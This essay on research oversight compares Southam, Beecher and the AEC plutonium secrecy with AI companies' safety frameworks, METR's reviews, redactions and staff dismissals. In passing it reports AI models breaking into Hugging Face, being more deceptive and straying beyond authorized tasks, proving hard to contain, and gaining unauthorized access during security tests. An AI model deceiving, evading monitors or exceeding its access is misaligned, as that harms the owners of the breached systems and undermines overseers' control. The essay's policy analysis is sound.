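Southam's study was one of many that Henry Beecher criticized on ethical grounds. Beecher's 1966 paper listed the Brooklyn injections as Example 17, directly after Willowbrook. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* traces the paper to a talk he gave to journalists in Michigan in the spring of 1965, in which he described 18 studies and said that ethical breaches were "almost, one fears, universal". Some colleagues attacked him for saying so in public. He added 32 examples and sent the result to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* eventually published a version with 22.

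Only two of the 50 studies mentioned consent. Journals did not expect researchers to report it, so the other 48 teams may have asked for it without saying so. Beecher picked the studies because they looked unethical, so his list can't show how common such research was.

Surveys from the period show how few formal rules constrained such research. In 1960 Louis Welt, a professor of medicine in North Carolina, asked university departments of medicine about their rules for experiments on people. Of the 66 that replied, eight had a written procedure. In another survey two years later, nine of 52 departments had a formal one. The rest relied on individual researchers to act ethically.

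Federal policy had required review committees for seven years when the sociologist Bernard Barber and his colleagues published *Research on Human Subjects* (1973). Barber's team had asked several hundred researchers what they would want to know about a potential collaborator. Scientific ability came up in 86% of the answers and concern for research subjects in 6%. People choosing a colleague may take basic decency for granted, so the researchers weren't necessarily callous. But self-governance works only if members of a profession pay attention to each other's conduct, and few of these researchers seem to have considered it.

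Beecher still didn't want committees to take over. He doubted that patients could ever give fully informed consent, and he called an intelligent, conscientious and responsible investigator the "more reliable safeguard". In 1961 he had objected when the Army wanted to write consent rules into its research contracts. He kept the researchers' names out of his 1966 paper to protect them from prosecution. The British physician Maurice Pappworth named researchers in a book published the next year. Harkness and colleagues think Beecher's gentler approach, coming from a member of the medical elite, had more immediate influence.

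Beecher had a point about committees, which read a plan in advance, while the investigator is in the room when a patient starts to look worse. A signed form also gives little protection if the doctor who explained it was dishonest. But Beecher's own career is a good argument against relying on the investigator. In the 1965 talk he admitted that some past work in his laboratory was open to criticism, which understated the problem, given his secret tests of mescaline and LSD. He was intelligent, well informed and troubled by the ethics of such research, but that didn't protect his subjects.

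Detailed rules aren't enough either. Germany's 1931 rules were considerably more comprehensive than the Nuremberg Code, according to the ACHRE report, yet about a decade later German physicians were freezing prisoners at Dachau. The 1931 rules relied heavily on physicians to supervise themselves, but that alone can't be blamed for the crimes, since the Nazi state could have overruled or abolished a review board too. Even in ordinary times, somebody has to enforce rules against the people they bind, and a profession may be slow to do this or even to adopt the rules. The American Medical Association did not specifically endorse informed consent in ordinary treatment until 1981.

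### Who decides at the AI companies

The leading AI companies are well ahead of the average medical department of 1960. They publish their written procedures and explain publicly when they change them. But each company still makes most of the important decisions itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up the improvement of AI itself. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models that reach the "High" threshold need sufficient safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified those safeguards.

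OpenAI staff test each model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision on every release, including how much remaining risk to accept, and can decide without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

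OpenAI also chooses which dangers to track. In the April 2025 revision, it dropped persuasion from the list, arguing that political manipulation did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change, which made it voluntary to test models for their ability to spread disinformation.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide whether the report is adequate and whether development and release should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board. The trustees can demand an outside review of a report, and the reviewers need their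 approval. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar plan. The company defines "critical capability levels", tests its models against them, and has internal councils review its response when a model reaches one.

The power to define a threshold is easy to underestimate. Anthropic's most important threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the pace is a demanding test because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, making training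 9 times as effective. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, so training becomes 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of research rises. Dramatic gains from AI tools would not count if other obstacles slowed research by as much. This is a sensible reading, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. But crossing the threshold also obliges the company to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, so its leaders were deciding when they must let outsiders check them. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic itself decides whether that amounts to a doubling. To its credit, it has allowed outside review without waiting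 for that decision, and the evaluation group METR published a review of part of its risk report in October.

### When a competitor has weaker rules

All three companies allow themselves to do less if other developers do less. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that it might adopt some measures only if the rest of the industry did too.

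Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause too, but the clause has a reasonable basis. If anybody can already use a competitor's unguarded model to plan an attack, guarding an equally capable model prevents less harm than it otherwise would. The condition about remaining more protective is also well designed. If every company obeyed it, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because only the safer of two companies could relax its safeguards, and it would have to stop while it was still the safer one. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, although it promises to share information to support its claim.

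Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to introduce a specified set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older policy as including a commitment to pause when the company could not keep risk at an acceptable level. That commitment applied by default, whatever competitors were doing, although Anthropic could revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. The new version replaced the commitment with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

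| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close, and all of them have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their measures, and to delay if necessary |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safety measures | No specific promise to delay |

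The bottom row matters most, because the leading companies are only months apart and one careless competitor is enough to put Anthropic there. In that situation, the policy requires more approval instead of a delay. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk other companies are creating anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also discuss its competitors' models and safeguards and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

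Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. And some safeguards that later models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

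These are good reasons to change the policy, and Anthropic published them instead of quietly defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, an option it says it considered. They support this particular change less well, because Anthropic had met the requirements for its existing models at reasonable cost. It also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic could reply that withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But the purpose of a promise to pause is to bind a company when pausing is expensive, and this one lasted less than two and a half years.

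Since then, the company has acted more cautiously than its rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security could keep pace with development. Together with the delay to pretraining, this is real evidence that its leaders will give something up for safety, although they can reverse the pause on their own.

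### How the companies have used their discretion

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is probably the best single piece of evidence for self-governance. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a flagship product during a close race, although no regulator had ordered the tests or the decision.

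It is hard to know how far this generalizes. The public hears when a company holds back a model but may never learn that one passed when it should have failed. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The decision therefore left a gap of weeks in its product line, and doesn't show what the company would do if fixing a model took a year.

OpenAI's handling of the original Astra model shows how a company can follow its own safety rule and still control what the rule requires. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company's safety framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports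 that the company paused work on Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and set out the stronger safeguards it required. OpenAI thus wrote the new standard while Astra was on hold, and also judged whether Astra met it.

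As a safeguard, OpenAI now runs automated checks on every token, or fragment of text, while training its most capable models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. These checks add roughly 20% to the computing power it needs. But Constantin also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider was better placed than OpenAI to judge what the model could do, yet the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated the model.

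Outsiders can't even be sure who is assessing the risks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more capable than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

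The report gives no number for "many", and these models are unreleased, so it does not show that either company put a dangerous product on sale. One could say that the system is working, because staff are raising doubts before release. But the report weakens the argument for leaving decisions to the experts, because the experts disagree, and in practice the ones in charge tend to decide. The same was true in Brooklyn, where Kagan, Leichter and Fersko were doctors too, but the hospital followed the doctors who wanted to go ahead.

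The report also raises the problem that a model that is hard to contain is already dangerous inside the company, whatever the company decides about release. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for every stage, starting with isolated environments for models under research. These safeguards are a sensible response, but people outside the company are the least able to check them.

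### What insiders know

Insiders know things about a model that others don't. They see it months before the public does, and they have its training data, records of its failures, and logs of what it did when nothing indicated it was being watched. They also know which tests they ran and abandoned. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. If so, the company's skill and care will matter however much outsiders are allowed to see. An inspector who didn't understand the technology could approve something dangerous or waste months on something harmless. Anthropic points out that no well-established organizations or procedures exist yet for the kind of outside review it wants.

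Much of this knowledge can be shared, however. Southam didn't tell his patients that the cells he injected were cancer cells, which they could have understood without knowing any immunology. AI is harder to explain, but the companies are already giving outside specialists access. The assessors in OpenAI's pilot examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workspace on site, under rules about disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If such arrangements work, the argument that only employees can know enough will weaken every year.

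Even a company that fully understood the risks could put its own interests ahead of society's. Suppose a company correctly estimates that releasing a model now instead of in three months carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. Waiting would cost the company $1 billion in profit and its customers another $1 billion in lost benefits. Society as a whole should wait, since it would pay $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. But if lawsuits and lost business would make the company bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss from releasing now is $500 million, so releasing now is more profitable. The company would have a financial reason to wait only if it expected to bear more than a fifth of the damage.

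Real executives may care about much more than money, as the decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and delay Anthropic's next model suggest. The example shows only that being right about the danger isn't enough, because somebody must also decide how much danger is acceptable and for whose benefit. The people who would be harmed have a stronger claim to a say in that decision than the people who would be paid. They are also entitled to refuse for reasons that experts find silly. The Regents thought a patient could refuse out of prejudice, and a public can likewise reject a risk through its legislature without being expert in machine learning.

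Company leaders accept much of this. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, have begun to call for published safety frameworks, though a law that requires a company to publish its rules can still let the company choose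 most of their content.

An outside authority would not have to know more about AI than the companies do. The Regents knew less about cancer than Southam, but they could take away his license, and hearing witnesses and examining the evidence was enough for them to decide that he had deceived his patients. However, they ruled more than two years after the injections. If developers are struggling to contain a model, an outside authority would need the power to intervene before the experiment.

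## Secrecy: the plutonium injections and unpublished evidence about AI models

An outside authority can stop an experiment only if it knows the experiment exists. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept reports about hospital patients injected with plutonium secret, and its officials cited lawsuits and bad publicity as their reasons in internal memos. AI companies also hold back evidence about their models, though some of their reasons are much better than the AEC's. Outside evaluators have read some of this evidence, but the public mostly has to rely on their account of what it shows.

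### Eighteen patients

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients: eleven in Rochester, New York, three in Chicago, three in San Francisco and one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, sponsored the experiments until the AEC took over its work in January 1947.

The project's workers were handling plutonium, which settles in bone and can cause cancer years later. Nobody could measure the plutonium inside a living worker, but chemists could measure the traces in his urine. To estimate the amount in his body from those traces, they needed to know what share of a known dose a person excretes each day. If the share is 0.01%, for example, a worker who excretes a ten-thousandth of a microgram a day is carrying about one microgram.

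The experiments had a serious purpose, and their results became the basis for widespread safety procedures, according to *The AEC's Reaction*, part of ACHRE's report. Those procedures protected workers but did nothing for the patients. Ebb Cade, a construction worker, was in the Oak Ridge hospital with broken bones from a car accident when he received the first injection. Simeon Shaw, a four-year-old with bone cancer, received one in San Francisco. The researchers mostly looked for patients they did not expect to live long, since a slow-developing cancer would matter less to such patients, but the diagnoses were not always right. Albert Stevens, a house painter diagnosed with stomach cancer, turned out to have an ulcer and lived another twenty years.

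One of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that the patients there had given some form of oral consent, but nobody had recorded it. Most of the other patients apparently never learned that they were in an experiment or that they had been injected with plutonium.

Military secrecy partly explains why doctors did not tell patients what they were injecting. The existence of plutonium was secret until August 1945, so a doctor could hardly have named it to a patient. But he could have said that the injection contained a dangerous substance, that it would not help the patient, and that the patient could refuse. *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), from the science policy news service FYI, quotes the Advisory Committee's conclusion that in the experiments most closely tied to national security, security considerations would not have prevented doctors from meeting the basic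 elements of voluntary consent.

### The memos of 1947

In December 1946 a former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients, which in his opinion contained nothing that the existing secrecy rules protected. An AEC declassification officer rejected the idea on February 28, 1947. He called the report "the most dangerous" of the documents because it described injecting people with plutonium, named the places and gave autopsy results. He warned that the researchers and the government were open to a "devastating lawsuit" unless the researchers had the right legal papers.

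The officer also wrote that the doctors had probably obtained consent, although the report did not mention any. ACHRE could not tell what he based this on, and suggested that he might have been creating a suitable record in case of a lawsuit.

On March 19 the head of the AEC's Medical Division agreed with the public relations staff that releasing the report would be unwise, "primarily because of medical legal aspects". He added that outside laboratories did not need the report because they could not get plutonium for experiments. The AEC reclassified it as "Restricted" on March 31.

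A memo from Colonel O. G. Haywood on April 17, titled "Medical Experiments on Humans", turned the decision about one report into a general rule that the AEC would keep documents about human experiments secret if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. The notes to ACHRE's *Chapter 13* describe how officials applied this rule. By May, declassification staff were applying it so strictly that they counted routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures as human experiments. An Army colonel had to explain that only deliberate injections and the like needed to be secret. In September, the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed that medical papers should count as unclassified only if, among other things, they would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the AEC.

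Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical reports before release. In February 1948, the insurance staff thought a paper on radiation and metals might arouse "some claim consciousness" among former employees, but they could not predict that publishing it would unfairly harm the AEC's interests. Those former employees were some of the people with the best reason to read the paper.

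In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory again asked the AEC to release the plutonium reports, on behalf of the laboratory's biology and health directors, one of whom had helped write the Chicago report. The directors believed publication would not be "prejudicial to the national interests". The AEC still refused, this time because the patients had received the plutonium for reasons other than treatment.

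The Argonne request comes close to testing whether national security was only a rationalization. People who knew the work said that security did not require secrecy, and the AEC kept the reports secret anyway. ACHRE does allow a more charitable interpretation, in which some officials sincerely believed that a public outcry would endanger national security by weakening the nuclear program. They may well have seen it that way in 1947. But this belief would justify hiding almost anything the public might object to, and it would have given those officials a reason to hide the worst things first.

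### A consent rule that decided what stayed secret

In April 1947 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for future experiments on patients. Researchers had to expect that the substance might help the patient, and at least two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood the explanation and was willing. In November he again required a possible benefit and asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing".

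These were good rules for their time, and stricter than what many hospitals followed twenty years later. But the AEC also used them to decide which records of past secret experiments it could release. An experiment had to have met both conditions, and all seventeen plutonium injections given before the letters had met neither. The rule was therefore most likely to keep a case secret when researchers had seriously wronged the patient. The AEC also circulated the rules so little that many of the researchers who were supposed to follow them probably never saw them.

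In July 1947, doctors in San Francisco gave the eighteenth injection to Elmer Allen, a railroad porter. They injected plutonium into his leg three days before surgeons amputated it for suspected bone cancer. They noted in his chart that they had explained that the procedure was experimental and that he had agreed. This was an improvement on the earlier cases, but the injection still broke Wilson's first condition because nobody expected the plutonium to help him.

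In 1950 scientists at Los Alamos and Rochester compiled a full account of the plutonium injections, which one of them hoped would be "the last word on the plutonium situation". The AEC marked it confidential and let few people see it. In 1971 Patricia Durbin, a researcher who wanted to use the data, persuaded officials to downgrade it to "Official Use Only", which meant outsiders could obtain it if they knew to ask. Researchers who examined some of the surviving patients in 1973 still didn't tell them about the plutonium. The public learned several of the patients' names only in 1993, when Eileen Welsome reported them in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. The plutonium records survived, whereas the CIA destroyed most of its MKULTRA files in 1973.

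### What the Advisory Committee found

The committee accepted that the government must keep some secrets, so it judged secrecy by the quality of the rules. It asked in the introduction to ACHRE's *Chapter 13* whether the rules were clear and known to everyone, whether they were reasonable, and whether officials honored them.

The AEC did badly on all of these counts. Its leaders said publicly that secrecy in science should go no further than national security required, but privately they also used it to avoid embarrassment and legal claims, and they kept some of the rules themselves secret. In 1951 a presidential order limited classification stamps to national security, but officials found other ways to withhold information, such as telling participants in meetings that certain information was unclassified but should not reach the press.

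The conclusion of ACHRE's *Chapter 13* also describes outright deception. The AEC denied conducting human experiments while its own Isotopes Division was advertising the success of such research. Government researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn babies for studies of nuclear fallout, and told themselves that this was not really deceit because part of the story was true.

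The secrecy was never total, however. After about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research, and many researchers published their results in medical journals. This makes the plutonium files look worse in one respect, because the AEC knew how to publish research on people and did so when the research was presentable.

According to FYI, the committee judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failure to deal honestly with the public. It recommended a personal apology to people whom researchers had used without their knowledge. It also recommended financial compensation for those among them whom the experiment had physically harmed, or whose part in it the government had tried to hide to avoid liability or embarrassment.

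### A rival and a patient

Witnesses complained to the committee that officials had kept secrets from the American public, not from the enemy. Keeping a fact from the enemy often means keeping it from the public too, because the enemy can read anything the newspapers print. But not every fact that matters to the public is useful to an enemy. Knowing how much plutonium American reactors produced would have helped a Soviet planner but not Albert Stevens. It is hard to see what the planner could have done with the fact that Stevens had plutonium in his bones, which mattered a great deal to Stevens himself.

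The plutonium excretion rates could have helped Soviet doctors monitor their own workers, a modest advantage to the Soviet program. That was a reason to keep the rates out of journals, but not to hide the injection from the man who received it, his family, or a doctor who might later have to explain his symptoms.

AI makes this separation harder, because nearly everyone may be at risk and a company can't tell the public something without also telling criminals and its rivals. A detailed description of how a model got past its monitors would help outsiders judge the danger, but it might also help someone defeat the monitors. One solution is to show the details to an evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusion, as Anthropic has now tried with METR.

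### What METR could see

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one.

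Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

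That last finding matters because any safety that comes from a model's inability to do much harm will disappear as models improve, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly. Anthropic will then have to rely more on monitoring, and the public evidence made the company look better on that safeguard.

There may have been good reasons to withhold the examples, since they could have shown an attacker what the monitors miss. The conclusion that the monitoring was weaker than it looked is much less useful to an attacker, and Anthropic let METR publish it. The company had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that during Anthropic's review they changed only wording, clarifications and some of the methodology, and none of their conclusions. A reader still has to trust that METR didn't soften anything in advance because it knew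 about the veto, but there is no sign that it did, and its remarks about the report were critical.

METR had far more access for a second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic also removed far more from this report. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

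The terms gave METR some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. The main drawback of the arrangement is that other experts, who might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, cannot examine what was redacted.

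### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Even an accurate public summary can leave out how close an estimate is to a threshold. The threshold in Anthropic's policy for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August Risk Report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

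METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In the earlier example, a year at the normal pace made AI training 9 times as effective, and a year at double the pace made it 81 times as effective. At 1.97 times the normal pace, the figure would be about 76, but at 1.3 times it would be only about 17. A company could honestly describe either pace as faster but not yet double, so someone who read only the public sentence could not tell them apart.

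The 1.97 figure is now public, so it is hard to believe that the rough size of the speed-up had to stay secret in August, though Anthropic may have reconsidered after talking to METR. The difference also mattered for oversight, because crossing the threshold triggers an outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

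Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down its doubts, showing them to an outsider and letting the outsider contradict its public wording, which the AEC's declassification officers never allowed anyone to do.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out, so the rules on what they may say affect how much the public can learn. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose equity, or shares in the company's profits, that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

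OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Altman may have signed them without noticing the provision, but people at OpenAI had put it there and used it as a threat.

Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements against criticism about risk, and to set up ways to raise concerns anonymously. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally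 discouraged staff from contacting the authorities. Some states have since passed laws to protect AI whistleblowers.

A separate duty of confidentiality already covered OpenAI's trade secrets. The promise not to criticize added protection only against embarrassment, since it would have applied even to a former employee who discussed published facts. It is the closest match to the 1947 memos in the recent history of AI companies, although the public learned of the promise within a few years instead of decades, and OpenAI didn't try to defend it.

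### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. It later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes early reports that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", and that its investigation found they had mishandled such information outside established procedures and broken the trust its work depended on. The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

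The three answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR but gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

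The letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. It urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, and to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models.

On October 9 OpenAI repeated that the researchers had violated clear policies. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details about what they had done.

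Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a sensible rule about documents and a company can enforce that rule more harshly when the documents are embarrassing. Judging between them would require knowing what the researchers shared, whether METR or the other recipients were already entitled to see it, and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the same rule. Most people would side with the company if the material included a way to steal model weights, but few would if it was an unflattering test result that METR had been hired to look for.

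OpenAI may have had a decent reason to say little in public, since employers usually don't discuss the conduct of former staff. But if Korbak's account is correct, the company also withheld the details from him, and protecting his privacy can't explain that. When a dismissal goes unexplained, even a justified one, the remaining researchers can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired, so they will probably say less.

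### Which reasons for withholding hold up

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Each covers certain details and leaves others that a company could still publish.

| Reason for withholding | What it can cover | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | How the company stores and guards them | Whether outside testers managed to break in |
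| Misuse | Working attacks, or steps toward a weapon | That a model can produce them, and how often safeguards failed |
| Privacy | Users' conversations and identities | Counts and anonymous summaries |
| Speeding up other developers | Research methods that work | Roughly how much faster research has become |

The last row is the most debatable. Even a rough figure might encourage rivals to invest more in automated research. A company also profits from hiding its best methods, but that doesn't make this reason for secrecy false. If Amodei is right that AI is advancing too fast, publishing methods for faster research would do harm, and METR's assessment seems to have contained some. The reason therefore fits at least part of what Anthropic redacted in November, but it fits the vague wording about a factor of two much less well.

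Of the other cases, the examples of weak monitoring could plausibly fall under misuse or security. OpenAI said the dismissals were meant to protect sensitive information, but it hasn't said what kind, so they could fit any row of the table or none. The exit agreements don't fit any row.

Legal liability isn't in the table either, although it was the AEC's chief worry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers who carefully document and disclose their safety practices reduce their exposure to lawsuits. American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, and following common practice is not always a defense. In a 1932 case, the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost even though many tugs sailed without one. A developer with a well-documented record of good safety practices is in a better position in such a court, and research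 on the nuclear industry suggests that insurers and lenders also notice a good safety record.

Openness probably does protect developers who have been careful, because their records reflect well on them. It would not have reassured the officer who feared a devastating lawsuit in 1947, because he had a record of an injection and no record of consent. Fear of liability therefore encourages secrecy most in the cases where the public most needs to know, which is a good reason for outsiders to reject it as an excuse.

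### When silence is informative

Economists argue that this kind of secrecy should break down. Suppose four companies privately know that their models have a 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of a serious failure. If none publishes, outsiders assume the average of 2.5% for each, so the two safest companies can improve their reputations by publishing. Outsiders then assume 3.5% for the two that remain silent, so the company at 3% publishes too. Only the company at 4% stays silent, and outsiders can guess that its model is the most dangerous.

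The argument works only if outsiders know there is something to publish. Only a small group knew about the plutonium injections, so outsiders drew no conclusion from the AEC's silence.

It can also fail when a safe company has a legitimate reason to stay silent. Suppose the company at 1% cannot publish because its evidence would help rivals. If the companies at 3% and 4% also stay silent, outsiders assume the average, about 2.7%, for all three. The two worse companies then look safer than they are, so neither gains by publishing.

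A company can't hide behind redactions if an evaluator who has read everything can say whether the hidden evidence changes the conclusion. METR's right to say that its findings depended on redacted material therefore matters more than it may seem. The right to describe the kind of evidence redacted is also valuable, because a redaction labeled "research method" means something different from one labeled "failed safety test". But the evaluator has to be believable, which is harder when the company can choose its evaluator, veto the report or dismiss employees who talk to the evaluator.

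### More openness than in 1947

AI companies now publish far more about their models' failings than the AEC ever did about its worst experiments. The first public account of the plutonium injections became available 26 years after Ebb Cade was injected, and only to people who knew to ask for it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the month it happened, and METR published a detailed investigation by the end of August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than 80 pages and has sections on how it might be wrong. For example, models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or may detect tests more often than it believes.

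The AEC published plenty of respectable research while it kept the plutonium reports secret, so the amount a company publishes doesn't prove its candor. AI companies also have to publish things they would prefer not to say, and some of their publications clearly include such things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other people's computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

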